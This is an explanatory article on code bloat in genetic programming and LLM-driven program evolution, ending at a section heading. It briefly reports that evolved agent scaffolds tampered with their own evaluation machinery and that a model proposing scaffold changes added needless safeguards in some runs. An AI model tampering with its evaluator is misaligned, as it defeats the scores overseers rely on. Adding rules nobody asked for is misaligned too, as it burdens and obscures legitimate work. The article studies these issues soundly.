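# Does Code Produced by Evolutionary Search Become Harder to Read over Generations?

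## What are evolved programs, bloat and agent scaffolds?

Evolutionary search improves computer programs automatically. The system keeps a stock of programs, makes altered copies of them, scores each copy by running it, and uses the higher-scoring programs to produce the next round. Genetic programming (GP), the classic form, dates back to the 1980s and alters programs at random. In LLM-driven evolution, a newer form that became popular after 2023, a large language model writes the altered copies.

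The score measures what a program does, but rarely whether a person can follow how the program works. In the early 1990s, GP researchers noticed that their programs often kept growing without a matching gain in score, and that much of the added code did nothing. Whether evolved code in general gradually becomes too hard for people to follow is therefore an old technical question, but it now matters in practice because people have to approve evolved code.

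Some of that code controls AI agents. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programming agents that revise themselves, reports that Google's Gemini CLI drafts new memories and skills from its past sessions but applies them only with approval. That approval gives little protection if the user cannot tell what the draft will do. The same problem is milder in hardware. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its evolutionary system AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit so "counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the company's next AI chips, but chip designers have strong methods for proving that a strange-looking circuit computes the same function as the one it replaces. No equally strong method exists for an agent's instructions and control code, and reading is still a large part of how people check them.

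### The genetic programming loop

A GP run starts from a population of random programs. Each is usually an expression tree, with operations such as + and × at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. Suppose the task is to find a formula that turns the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 2, 6 and 12. (These outputs come from x² + x, which the system is not given.) The system runs each candidate on the four inputs and adds up its errors. This total is the candidate's fitness, the score used to choose which programs to keep and vary, and here lower is better. The formula x × 2 returns 0, 2, 4 and 6, so its total error is 8. The formula (x + 1) − 3 has a total error of 22.

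The system then selects parents, most commonly by tournament selection. It draws a few programs at random and makes the best one a parent, so even mediocre programs have some chance of reproducing. Suppose the two formulas above each win a tournament. Crossover then picks a random node in each tree, cuts out the first parent's subtree at that node, and puts a copy of the second parent's subtree in its place. Square brackets mark the two cuts in the drawing.

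```
 Parent 1: x × 2      Parent 2: (x + 1) − 3      Child: x × (x + 1)

      ×                        −                        ×
     / \                      / \                      / \
    x  [2]                  [+]  3                    x   +
                            / \                          / \
                           x   1                        x   1
```

The child gets all four outputs right, but the choice of cut was lucky. If the system had picked the x in the first parent and the 3 in the second, the child would have been 3 × 2, which returns 6 for every input and is off by 16.

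Mutation, the other source of variation, replaces a random subtree with a new one. Typical settings use crossover for 90 per cent or more of the offspring and mutation for around 1 per cent. The system then scores the new programs and repeats the process. Each round of selection, variation and scoring is called a generation, and a run continues until a program is good enough or time runs out.

Crossover can cut a program at any point, so every subtree has to work in every position. For this reason, GP mostly evolves expressions in small purpose-built languages and seldom in anything like Python. Crossover moves code between programs without adding to the total. In the example, the first parent grows from three nodes to five, but the reverse swap would shrink the second parent from five nodes to three, leaving 2 − 3. There are several competing explanations for why programs still grow over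 the generations.

### Bloat, introns and effective code

*Controlling Bloat* (Silva, 2008), a doctoral thesis that surveys the theories and remedies, defines bloat as "an excess of code growth without a corresponding improvement in fitness". The child in the drawing has two more nodes than its first parent, but by this definition its growth is not bloat, because it needs every one of them.

The expression x + (y − y) returns x for any value of y. The single node x is the effective code, the part that affects the output. The other four nodes form an intron, code in an evolved program that has no effect on what the program returns. Bloat occurs if a population moves from x to x + (y − y) and then to longer expressions of the same sort, because its programs grow while their fitness stays the same.

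Silva recounts that most of the evolved programs in John Koza's first book on GP contained code that he could delete without changing the results, and that he routinely tidied the winning programs by hand at the end of a run. Two years after the book, Peter Angeline named these passages introns because they slightly resembled the non-coding stretches in genes. He thought they might be useful as places where crossover could cut without doing damage.

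Silva distinguishes two kinds of intron. Inviable code cannot affect the result however it changes, because it never runs or because the program ignores its return value. An example is the y × y in "if 1 > 2 then y × y, else x". Unoptimised code runs but cancels out. The y − y above is an example, and a single mutation could turn it into y − 3, which would change the output. Someone simplifying the finished program can delete both kinds, but someone predicting the next generation has to distinguish them, because only mutations to unoptimised code can change the output.

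Silva's objection to bloat is that storing, running and recombining useless code uses up computing time until the search stalls. The objection has little to do with readability, and the thesis even lists as a strength of GP that its solutions usually come in a form users can understand and modify. That is fair for a formula of a dozen nodes but less obvious for a tree of several thousand.

### When a language model writes the variants

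*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) traces LLM-driven evolution to two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which evolves one function inside a fixed program. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced the later system, which can evolve entire codebases, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

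The loop keeps the outline of GP. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes it in five stages:

1. The system picks one or more parents from a database, going by their scores.
2. It builds a prompt from the parent's source code, a description of the problem and instructions for improvement.
3. The language model replies with new code.
4. An evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
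5. The database stores program and score for later rounds.

A run repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. FunSearch, with a small and fast model, drew on the order of a million samples.

FunSearch uses a simple prompt. It shows the model two earlier versions of a function, sorted by score with the weaker one first and named, for instance, priority_v0 and priority_v1. Below them is the bare header of priority_v2, and the model writes the body. The numbering indicates which version did better. The model can draw on what the two parents have in common, which is the closest this loop comes to crossover. Other systems show the model one parent and have it write either a diff, which lists lines to delete and lines to add, or a full rewrite. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* replaces the single model call with a coding agent that works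 in its own copy of the project and consults the database as it works.

The model returns a different sort of variant. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which describes AlphaEvolve's use on mathematical problems, contrasts its changes with random character flips because they respect the language's syntax and draw on the parent programs and a human expert's advice. The code is ordinary Python or C++, with variable names and room for comments. The model can also tidy the code. Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits in 121 recorded runs into nine types, including pruning, which removes code, and refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour. Subtree crossover can shorten a program by chance, but it cannot refactor one.

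A model may not tidy up code in practice, and an evaluator that scores only behaviour gives no credit to a cleaner program with the same output. FunSearch is a partial exception because it favours shorter programs, as well as higher-scoring ones, when it draws parents from its database.

### Agent scaffolds

A language model by itself only turns text into text. An agent scaffold is the code, prompts and tools around the model that make it an agent: the part that feeds it files, carries out its commands, returns the results and decides when to stop. Many papers from 2026 call this a harness. Zhou and colleagues write a coding agent at step t of its evolution as

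A_t = (S_t, H_t, θ_t)

where S stands for assets (memory, skills, tools, and the context and prompts the model receives), H for architecture (the control code, the order of work stages and the division of labour among several agents), and θ for the parameters of the model. The scaffold is everything except θ.

Every part of the scaffold can evolve. A new variant may have an extra sentence in its prompt, a search tool that its parent lacked, or a changed rule for when to retry a failed command. Zhou and colleagues describe evolved control logic that records which output files have passed validation and blocks any later command that would delete or reset them. The system scores a variant by running it on benchmark tasks and counting how many it solves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the source code of its own agents, works this way.

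Zhou and colleagues' definition of this group excludes AlphaEvolve, because AlphaEvolve evolves programs that solve a task, not the agent that writes them. For a reviewer, the difference is how many tasks a flaw can affect. A flawed packing algorithm produces bad packings, but a flawed memory can mislead the agent on every task where the agent retrieves it, and a flawed rule for validating or ending work may affect every task the agent takes on.

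It is also less clear what counts as an intron in a scaffold. Algebra is enough to show that y − y is idle, but finding out whether the sentence "check your work before you submit" is idle in a prompt requires running the agent many times with and without it, because a language model's output varies from run to run. The result may hold for one model but not for its successor.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

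Complaints that evolved code becomes unreadable usually combine four claims: the code gets longer, more of it has no effect, it is harder to read, and it is harder to audit. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

A computer can easily count the nodes, lines or tokens in every program of a run, which largely explains why so many papers plot program size. But a longer program need not contain more idle code. For example, x × (x + 1) is longer than x, yet every part of it affects the result. To find out whether code is idle, someone has to delete or disable pieces and run the program again. Silva cites evidence that under some conditions, particularly where crossover is destructive, introns (idle code) in the population go along with shorter and simpler effective code, which a plot of total size would not show.

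Legibility is how easily a person can work out what code does and why, so measuring it requires asking people questions about the code. A good comment makes a program easier to follow but has no effect on the output, so the amount of inert material in a program does not determine its legibility. Shorter code can also be harder to read. The expression (n & (n − 1)) == 0 tests whether a positive whole number n is a power of two. A loop that keeps halving n takes several lines to do the same job, but most readers would probably understand the loop sooner.

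People can learn from evolved code when it is readable. While searching for cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line, Romera-Paredes and colleagues inspected an evolved function that scored twelve-coordinate vectors and noticed that it treated the coordinates in four groups of three. They confirmed the symmetry and used it to construct larger objects than they had before. This is a single success that the team chose to report, and the function was small, but it shows how people can benefit from the interpretability that Google DeepMind lists, along with ease of debugging, among the advantages of evolving human-readable code.

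Auditability is how reliably and quickly a reviewer can find faults or unwanted behaviour in a program. A fair test would plant known faults, hand the code to reviewers, and record how many they find and how long they take. Readability helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. FunSearch produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, which a computer can quickly check by testing about 22 million triples, so nobody needs to understand the program that generated the points. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of self-improving agents that found evolved scaffolds tampering with the machinery that evaluated them. Some of these edits persisted in the best agent's lineage, the chain of parents leading back to the starting program. An edit that changes what a scaffold logs could be a single clear line, and a reviewer could understand that line but miss its effect on the score.

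The same survey shows how easily the claims merge. Zhou and colleagues write that when each fix simply adds another rule or tool, the scaffold becomes "larger, more coupled, and harder to audit", which may well be right. One experiment they discuss in the same passage tested whether a model that proposes scaffold changes would install a safeguard against a violation that had never occurred. It did so in 15 of 60 runs when harmless input resembled a familiar rule, and in none when the input was featureless. A loop that only adds components then kept the pointless safeguard. The experiment counted superfluous rules, which bears on length and inertness, but it did not measure how much longer a reviewer would need to find a real fault among them.

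## Why do programs grow under genetic programming?

Subtree crossover only moves code around, so a population changed by crossover alone would keep the same average size, apart from chance fluctuations. GP populations grow nonetheless, so larger programs must be selected as parents more often than smaller ones. Theories of bloat disagree about why this happens, especially once scores have stopped improving.

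### The size equation

In the early 2000s Riccardo Poli and Nicholas McPhee put this reasoning into an equation. It holds for any crossover that treats its two parents alike when it picks the cutting points. The expected average size of the next generation is then the expected size of a selected parent:

E[μ(t+1)] = Σ ℓ × p(ℓ, t)

Here μ(t) is the average program size in generation t, p(ℓ, t) is the probability that selection picks a program of size ℓ, and the sum runs over all sizes. No term for crossover remains in the equation.

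The equation becomes simpler under fitness-proportional selection, in which a program's chance of becoming a parent equals its share of the population's total fitness. In a population of N programs with mean fitness f̄, a program of fitness f has the probability f / (N × f̄). The expected size of a parent is therefore the mean of size × fitness, divided by f̄. Subtracting the current mean size leaves

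expected change in mean size = Cov(size, fitness) / mean fitness

The covariance is positive if the larger programs tend to be the fitter ones. Take four programs, with a higher fitness now meaning a better program:

| Size | Fitness | Chance of selection | Distance from mean size × distance from mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2/12 | (−7.5) × (−1) = 7.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 3/12 | (−2.5) × 0 = 0 |
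| 15 | 4 | 4/12 | 2.5 × 1 = 2.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 3/12 | 7.5 × 0 = 0 |

The mean size is 12.5 and the mean fitness is 3. The covariance is the average of the last column, 2.5. Dividing it by the mean fitness gives 0.83, so the expected mean size rises from 12.5 to 13.33.

The largest program did not cause this. Its fitness is exactly average, so it adds nothing to the covariance. Three quarters of the growth comes from the smallest program, which scores badly and leaves few descendants. If the program of size 20 had a fitness of 1, the covariance would be −1.25 and the expected mean size would fall to 12. If all four had the same fitness, the expected change would be zero. (Many GP systems select by tournament. The sum over sizes still holds for them, but the covariance formula is then only a guide.)

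The equation applies to both useful growth and bloat. Bloat is harder to explain because the covariance has to stay positive after larger programs no longer do anything that smaller ones cannot.

An early experiment by Walter Tackett fits the equation. In his 1994 thesis, as Silva recounts, Tackett found that growth was directly proportional to selection pressure, or how strongly the system favours its better programs. When he ignored fitness and picked parents at random, there was no bloat, and later experimenters got the same result. Lee Altenberg had suggested that the recombination operator causes growth regardless of selection, because programs cannot shrink below a minimum size but can always get longer. Tackett's result counted against this theory, but it does little to separate the remaining ones because, as Silva points out, they all rely on selection for fitness at some point.

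### Hitchhiking and protection from crossover

Tackett's own explanation was hitchhiking. The term comes from genetic algorithms, which evolve strings of fixed length. In these algorithms, a useless stretch of string can spread through the population because it happens to sit next to a very good one. Tackett thought idle code spread through GP populations in the same way. A program with a valuable subtree has many offspring, and any idle code attached to that subtree spreads with it.

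This explains how a particular piece of junk can become common, but it is less convincing as an explanation of steady growth. Suppose two programs contain the same valuable subtree, one with three idle nodes attached and the other with three hundred. They score the same, so selection does not favor the longer one, and by the size equation this pair contributes nothing to growth. For selection to make programs grow, the extra nodes would have to bring some further advantage.

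Programs may also grow because idle code protects them from crossover. This idea is about as old as the hitchhiking explanation. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, note that Tackett credited it to the programmer Andrew Singleton. Suppose a program has 20 nodes, all of them effective. Any crossover cut lands in working code and will probably do damage. Now add 180 idle nodes. If every node is equally likely to be the cutting point, nine cuts in ten land in idle code, and most of the children work as well as their parent. The longer program scores no better than the shorter one, but more of its children survive to reproduce.

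There is good support for the premise that crossover usually does harm. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites several studies in which genetic operators were more likely to worsen a program than to improve it, and a large share of recombinations did not affect fitness. Tackett nevertheless rejected the protection theory. He tried brood recombination, a less harmful form of crossover that makes many children from each pair of parents, cutting at different points each time, and keeps only the best. If idle code multiplied because it shielded programs from damage, this should have reduced it, but the programs grew just as much.

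Terence Soule and James Foster tested the protection theory more directly. They changed crossover so that a child entered the population only if it was strictly better than its parents; otherwise a parent took its place. A damaged child could then never replace a sound program, so padding was no longer needed for protection. Programs grew much less than under standard crossover, as the theory predicts. Sean Luke objected that the rule also fills each generation with unaltered copies of parents, so it might only delay growth by slowing evolution as a whole.

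Luke then ran the experiment that did most to weaken the theory. Silva describes the procedure, called marking, which identifies inviable code (code that cannot affect the result however it changes) and prevents crossover from cutting inside it. All cuts then fall on viable code, so a large inviable region gives a program no protection. The amount of inviable code dropped significantly, but *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns* (Luke, 2000) reports that preventing inviable code from spreading increased tree growth.

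From this Luke argued that trees grow for some reason other than inviable code, and that larger trees then have more room for such code, which reverses the cause and effect in the usual account. The matter was far from settled. *Controlling Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, also published in 2000, still named introns as the apparent major cause of bloat.

Luke's experiment is strong evidence against the narrow claim that programs grow because inviable code protects them. It is weaker evidence about unoptimised code, such as y − y, which runs but cancels out. Marking left that code open to crossover, and Silva reports that the unoptimised code kept the trees growing. Much of the protection theory also came from research on linear GP, in which programs are lists of instructions instead of trees, and most of the tree experiments supporting it counted only inviable code. Even for linear GP,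 Markus Brameier and Wolfgang Banzhaf later traced growth mainly to neutral crossovers, which leave fitness unchanged, rather than to destructive ones.

### Removal bias

Soule also tried a more lenient version of his crossover, which accepted children that were as good as their parents or better. It still rejected every damaged child. Growth had been low under the strict rule, but under the lenient one the programs grew substantially, although less than with standard crossover. Protection from damage therefore could not explain all the growth. Only the neutral children, those with the same fitness as their parents, could account for the difference between the two rules, so Soule looked for a reason why they would be larger than their parents.

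Soule identified one cause of growth, which he called removal bias, in the structure of program trees. If an inviable region has five nodes, a cut inside it can remove at most five, while the subtree that crossover inserts may have five hundred. The child's fitness will not change in either case. To remove more than five nodes, crossover has to cut higher in the tree and take working code too, which will probably do damage. Additions and removals balance over all the children, but those that keep their parents' fitness include more large additions than large removals, and selection keeps these children.

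Luke's objection about copied parents applies here too, since the strict rule copies even more of them than the lenient one does. According to Silva, average fitness improved more slowly under the strict rule than under the lenient one, but still faster than with standard crossover. This makes it hard to argue that evolution had stalled. Soule and Robert Heckendorn later added more specific evidence that crossover tends to do more damage when it removes a larger branch, whereas the size of the inserted branch hardly matters.

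Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, provides numbers that bear on this. He evolved programs for the 6-multiplexer, a small logic circuit in which two address bits select one of four data bits. There are 64 possible inputs, so a perfect program scores 64. In one typical run he collected the 6,695 children that scored less than 64 although both their parents were perfect. He compared each child with its first parent, the one from which it inherits its root:

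| Damaged child compared with its first parent | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 3,428 | 51% |
| Larger | 2,018 | 30% |
| Same size | 1,249 | 19% |

Removal bias contributed only a little to growth in this run. Damaging crossovers tended to remove more code than they added, as Soule would expect, but Langdon found a much larger effect in the parents. In 90 per cent of the cases, the first parent was smaller than the population average, and the gap was on average far bigger than the amount of code lost in the crossover. Small perfect programs had fragile offspring, which were mostly small as well. When selection discarded these offspring, the average size went up.

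Luke proposed a more general version of the idea that does not depend on introns. The deeper in a tree a change occurs, the less it tends to affect the output, and so the less likely it is to do damage. A large tree has deeper nodes than a small one, so its offspring are less likely to be damaged on average. Deep branches are also small, so safe changes remove little code. In Luke's account, inviable code becomes common because large trees have room for it, which is consistent with his marking experiment.

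### More long programs than short ones

In *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997), William Langdon and Riccardo Poli begin with the fact that the same function can be written in endlessly many ways, such as x, x + (y − y) and x × 1. Vastly more of these are long than short. A tree built only from two-input operations has 5 possible shapes if it has 7 nodes and 16,796 if it has 21, before counting the choices of operation or variable at each node.

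The argument also depends on good programs being about as common among long programs as among short ones. If they became rarer with length, that could cancel out the larger number of long programs. Langdon explains in a tutorial that, above a certain threshold length, the proportion of programs that compute any given function no longer depends on length. He had experimental evidence of this for trees and a proof for linear programs. When a search rarely finds better programs and accepts equally good ones, it will therefore come across long versions far more often than short ones.

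The shape of evolved trees fits this explanation. Random binary trees have a typical depth of about √(2π × size), and Langdon and Banzhaf found that their evolved trees stayed close to that depth, even at sizes in the millions of nodes. For a tree of 15 million nodes, the formula gives a depth of about 9,700. This resemblance to random trees is expected if most of the growth is drift into the region of the search space where most programs are, but there would be little reason for it if every extra branch served a purpose.

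But counting cannot be the whole explanation. If the short and long versions of a program score the same and pass on their abilities equally well, the covariance between size and fitness is zero, and under subtree crossover the mean size should not change on average. Langdon and Poli's argument therefore also relies on crossover being destructive. Selection keeps rejecting children that are worse than their parents, and the population drifts among the programs that remain. The theory does not explain why a disproportionate share of the rejected children should be small. Removal bias, Luke's depth argument and crossover bias are attempts to explain this.

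Silva notes that this argument applies to any search that progressively improves programs of variable length and scores them with a fixed test. It therefore applies whether crossover, mutation or another method produces the variants.

### Crossover bias

Stephen Dignum, Poli and their colleagues published the most recent of the major theories from 2007 onwards. They started from the fact that crossover leaves the mean program size unchanged and studied how it affects the spread of sizes.

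Over many generations, crossover alone pushes a population towards a lopsided distribution of program sizes (a Lagrange distribution of the second kind), with a great many small programs and a long tail of large ones. For example, two parents might have 21 nodes each. If crossover replaces the first parent at its root with a single leaf from the second, the child has one node. The reverse swap puts the whole first parent where that leaf was, which makes a child of 41 nodes. The average size is still 21, but the two programs are no longer the same size. If the system chooses all nodes with equal probability, about one crossover in forty produces a single-node child from the first parent in this way.

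Programs of one or three nodes are useless for almost any task worth solving, so selection removes them from this distribution, which raises the average size. The next round of crossover produces more tiny programs, and selection removes them again. Most of the growth comes from removing the smallest programs, as it did on a smaller scale in the four-program example.

The theory does not need idle code, so it is easy to reconcile with Luke's experiment. It also led to predictions that Dignum and Poli could check. Silva reports that populations that begin close to the lopsided distribution bloat more readily than those that begin with a conventional mix of sizes, and that the pull towards small programs is stronger when the mean size is low. The most surprising result Silva lists is that a cap on program size speeds up growth early in a run, because it encourages the spread of small programs.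 Operator equalisation, a method that controls the distribution of sizes directly, grew out of this work. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* states in general terms that if reasonably fit programs have some minimum size, repeated selection and subtree crossover will produce bloat, and that the bloat is worse if crossover has had time to spread out the sizes before selection begins.

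The theory's main limitation is that its distribution is a property of subtree crossover, while programs can also bloat when mutation is the only operator. The theory also doesn't describe very old populations exactly. When Langdon compared the sizes in his long runs with the predicted distribution, the peak and both tails were roughly in the right place. But in every generation he examined after the 35th, at least one group of trees had sizes more alike than crossover alone would produce, because even slight selection was still affecting the population.

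### Which explanations fit together

Most of these theories can be true at once. Soule's removal bias and Luke's depth argument, which includes it as a special case, explain why harmless changes tend to make programs larger. Crossover bias explains where the small, unfit programs come from. Langdon and Poli's counting argument explains why programs can always drift towards greater length. All of these theories agree with the size equation, as any explanation must. The main disagreement was over whether idle code causes growth or results from it.

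Langdon's long runs suggest that each side was partly right. His logic programs used only four operations (AND, OR, NAND and NOR). Evolution combined these into constants, which are subtrees that return the same value for every input. For instance, combining any signal with its opposite using AND always gives 0. Code beneath a constant has no effect on the program's output, and changes to that code rarely break the constant. In a typical run, the entire population first reached the perfect score at generation 312. Langdon found that over the next 500 generations, 99.6 per cent of children differed from their first parent only in code beneath a constant.

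In each generation of 500 programs, about 498 were children changed beneath a constant, and on average only 1.9 of these lost any fitness. The remaining two or so were changed elsewhere, and on average 0.8 of them lost fitness. A change beneath a constant therefore did harm less than half a per cent of the time, compared with around 40 per cent for a change anywhere else. One tree from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, but only 111 of them, clustered around the root, had any effect.

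Idle code does protect evolved programs very effectively, at least in runs of this length, but most of the protection does not come from the inviable code of the original theory. Langdon concluded that the constants could account for how uniform the population's scores became, and that introns in the narrow sense could not. Luke's marking experiment would not have removed this kind of protection, because a constant is unoptimised code, so it runs, and changes beneath it can in principle alter the result. These findings don't show that protection starts the growth. Crossover bias does not need idle code to begin and is strongest when programs are small, so it is the better candidate to explain growth early in a run. Protection could matter more later, once there is a core worth protecting and plenty of code around it.

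Researchers broadly agree that bloat requires selection for fitness and that crossover alone does not raise the average program size. They have not agreed on one theory that explains every observation. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming*, written seventeen years after the first crossover-bias papers, still presents both the crossover-bias theory and the protective effect of introns.

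### How fast programs grow, and whether they stop

After the first few generations, tree size usually follows a power law, growing in proportion to the number of generations raised to some exponent. Doubling the number of generations doubles tree size if the exponent is 1 and quadruples it if the exponent is 2. Langdon predicted that the exponent would approach 2 as trees became very large. He measured exponents between 1.2 and 1.5 over the first fifty generations, according to an abstract listed by Sciweavers, an index of research papers.

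The longest runs come from Langdon and Banzhaf, who asked GP to approximate the curve x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points. They used crossover only, chose parents in tournaments of seven, and let the runs continue after finding a good solution. Smaller populations left more memory for each tree:

| Population | Runs | Largest tree (million nodes) | Growth exponent, generations 10 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
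| 4,000 | 10 | 15, the limit | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| 500 | 6 | 400, the limit | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| 48 | 11 | 397 | 1.3 to 2.1, where a fit was possible |

Programs normally grow under these settings, but not always. In the first run with 4,000 programs, the fitted curve rises from about 140 nodes at generation 10 to about 34,000 at generation 1,000. All ten runs of that size ended because a tree reached the limit, after between 2,323 and 11,750 generations. Four of the runs with 48 programs lasted a million generations. In one of those, more than 90 per cent of the trees ended up with five nodes, because the population had converged early to a small program that crossover could copy reliably.

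Not all of this growth was bloat in the strict sense, because many of the runs kept finding better approximations for thousands of generations, although the gains were tiny compared with the increase in size. The end of one run with 500 programs is a clearer example of bloat. The last improvement came at generation 108,763, and the run continued for another 2,819 generations. Langdon and Banzhaf report that an average of only 0.38 children per generation scored worse than the rest during that time, which was still enough to double the average size of the trees.

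Tournaments magnify the effect of even a single unfit program. In his logic runs, which had 500 programs and tournaments of seven, Langdon calculated that one unfit program influences about 14 of the 1,000 parent choices in its generation. Since unfit programs tend to be smaller than average, each of these choices raises the mean size slightly, and the increases add up over thousands of generations.

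The same reasoning implies that bloat might eventually stop. Suppose a program of size S depends on a core of C nodes. A random cut hits the core with probability C/S, so in a population of N programs, crossover hits about N × C/S cores per generation. This number falls below one when trees grow larger than N × C. Beyond that size, many generations contain no damaged programs. In those generations, all programs have the same score, selection is random, and size is as likely to fall as to rise. The average core in Langdon's main experiment had 497 nodes, so the turning point for 500 programs is about 248,500 nodes.

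Langdon tested this with ten runs of 50 programs over 100,000 generations. He expected a limit at around 25,000 nodes. The trees grew far beyond that, to maximum sizes between 3.6 million and 115 million, but they also shrank again. At the end of each run the average size was between 0.01 and 6 per cent of the maximum, and the median over all runs and generations was 42,507. Size varied widely around a level of roughly the predicted order of magnitude, so the limit is loose at best, and it is far above the size of program that anyone would try to read.

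The curve-fitting runs did not settle down this way, apart from a few unsuccessful ones with tiny populations. The logic task has only 65 possible scores, so a population soon runs out of improvements and all its programs score the same. An approximation to a curve can nearly always get slightly better or worse. Even among trees of hundreds of millions of nodes, crossover kept producing a few worse programs, so selection still had differences in fitness to act on. Langdon and Banzhaf leave open whether bloat on such tasks would ever end, given enough memory.

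Mathematicians have proved something firmer for a much simpler system, the (1+1) GP. It keeps one program, mutates it, and replaces it with the mutant unless the mutant is worse. On a test problem called Majority, programs are collections of n variables and their negations, and a program scores a point for each variable that is present at least as often as its negation. Surplus copies can pile up without affecting the score, so there is plenty of scope for bloat. Earlier proofs had to assume some upper limit on it. Newer ones do without that assumption and show that the expected number of steps to a perfect score is at most of the order of

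T log T + n (log n)³

where T is the size of the starting program. If the system also rejects any larger mutant that scores no better, the expected number is of the order of T + n log n. On this problem, then, bloat can slow the search by no more than logarithmic factors.

The actual number of steps may be even smaller. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018), a survey of such proofs, reports a conjecture, based on experiments, that T + n log n steps are enough even without controlling size. When the survey appeared, nobody had proved that favouring shorter programs makes this search faster in the long run. However, the theorems concern a single program under mutation and do not cover the growth that selection and crossover produce in a population.

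## How much evolved code does nothing, and can it be removed?

Most of the code in a long GP run does nothing, so a reader could skip it if a tool reliably marked it. How well a tool can do this depends on why the code does nothing.

### Unused results and operations that cancel

The easiest case is linear GP, where programs are lists of instructions. Each instruction reads one or two registers (named storage places such as r1 and r2), computes a value and writes it to a register. The output is the final value of the output register, here r0. Brameier (2004), in *On Linear Genetic Programming*, distinguishes two kinds of intron (code that doesn't affect the output) in these programs. A structural intron writes to a register whose value never reaches the output. A semantic intron writes to a register that the output depends on, but the operation makes no difference. The simplest example is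 r0 = r0 × 1. Another is an instruction that runs only if r1 is both greater than 2 and at most 1.

Trees have no structural introns, because every node passes its value up towards the root. Any idle code in a tree is therefore a semantic intron, whether it cancels out, like y − y, or never runs. A tool can find structural introns by following register names, but it needs some information about what the operations do to find semantic ones.

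### The backward pass

Brameier's procedure for removing structural introns resembles the way compilers remove dead code. It works backward from the last instruction, keeping a list of the registers whose current values still matter, which at first contains only the output register. If an instruction writes to a register that is not on the list, it is a structural intron. Otherwise the procedure keeps the instruction, removes the register it writes to from the list, and then adds the registers it reads.

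Take this program, with input x and output r0:

```
1   r1 = x * x
2   r2 = x + 3
3   r1 = r1 + 1
4   r3 = r2 * r2
5   r0 = r1 - 1
```

| Step | Instruction | List before the step | Decision | List after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5: r0 = r1 − 1 | r0 | keep | r1 |
| 2 | 4: r3 = r2 × r2 | r1 | remove | r1 |
| 3 | 3: r1 = r1 + 1 | r1 | keep | r1 |
| 4 | 2: r2 = x + 3 | r1 | remove | r1 |
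| 5 | 1: r1 = x × x | r1 | keep | x |

The backward pass discards instruction 4 before it reaches instruction 2, so it never adds r2 to the list and discards instruction 2 as well. Someone reading from the top might think instruction 2 matters because instruction 4 uses r2.

The three remaining instructions compute x² + 1 − 1. The single instruction r0 = x × x would give the same result. The pass keeps the +1 and the −1 because it only tracks which registers feed into which, and both instructions feed into the result.

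If an instruction is conditional, the register it writes to stays on the list, because the instruction may not run and the register would then keep its earlier value. The procedure does not cover programs with loops or with jumps over more than one instruction.

The pass visits each instruction once, so its running time is proportional to program length. Brameier says it takes about as long as running the program on one test case. His system scores a stripped copy of each program and keeps the original, with its introns, in the population. If a share p of the instructions are structural introns, scoring becomes about 1/(1 − p) times faster. In ten runs on a curve-fitting task, the share settled at around 80 per cent, so scoring should have become about five times faster. The average running time fell from 6,250 to 1,375 seconds, a factor of 4.5.

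Brameier also suggests making semantic introns less likely, for example by leaving 0 and 1 out of the constants that programs may use. He argues that structural introns help too, because if evolution can easily produce idle code that a tool can strip, there is less pressure to produce the kind that is hard to find.

### Effects that fade before they reach the output

Some code feeds into the output but hardly influences it, because most operations discard information. For example, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so an error that changes the first pair of numbers into the second disappears at the addition. Multiplication by zero hides any error in the other factor. In a deeply nested program, an error reaches the output only if it passes through every operation between its origin and the root. *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2022) measured how rarely this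 happens.

He evolved trees to produce the first twenty Fibonacci numbers, let ten runs continue for 1,000 generations, and took one tree from each. The trees had between 771 and 131,159 nodes. For each node in every tree, he replaced the value with a random 32-bit integer and checked whether the output changed on each of the twenty test cases. Of these 9,743,720 injected errors, 99.7 per cent left the output unchanged.

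In a second experiment Langdon added only 1 to each value, and the results were almost the same. Five of the ten trees reproduced the sequence perfectly. These five had between 771 and 53,305 nodes, but the percentages he reports imply that adding 1 changed an output at only 17 to 58 nodes in each. Those nodes were close to the root. Each extra level of nesting eliminated 18 to 28 per cent of the remaining errors, so 14 to 23 levels reduced them a hundredfold.

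The size of an error mattered little because of the operations that stopped it. Langdon looked at the small errors that disappeared at the same node in all twenty tests. A fifth of them disappeared at a multiplication by zero. The rest disappeared at a function that looks up the program's answer to an earlier test case and returns a default value if the lookup is invalid. If the lookup is invalid both with and without the error, the function returns the same default.

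A program may still need code that is insensitive to changes. Suppose a program returns a if x is greater than 5 and b otherwise, and x is 100. Adding 1 to x doesn't change the result, but the program still needs x. Or suppose a program multiplies two parts that both equal zero. Changing either part alone has no effect, but changing both does. A count of insensitive nodes is therefore only a rough guide to how much code someone could delete.

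The same fading of errors that makes programs robust also makes tests less effective. Langdon points out that an error deep in the code may fade before a test can detect it, yet still affect a user later. He suggests measuring closer to the code being tested, since most errors no longer show beyond five to seven levels. The problem extends beyond evolved programs. Langdon also reports that C and C++ programs can tolerate many changes to their source code, and that deeply nested code tends to tolerate more.

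### How large the idle share is

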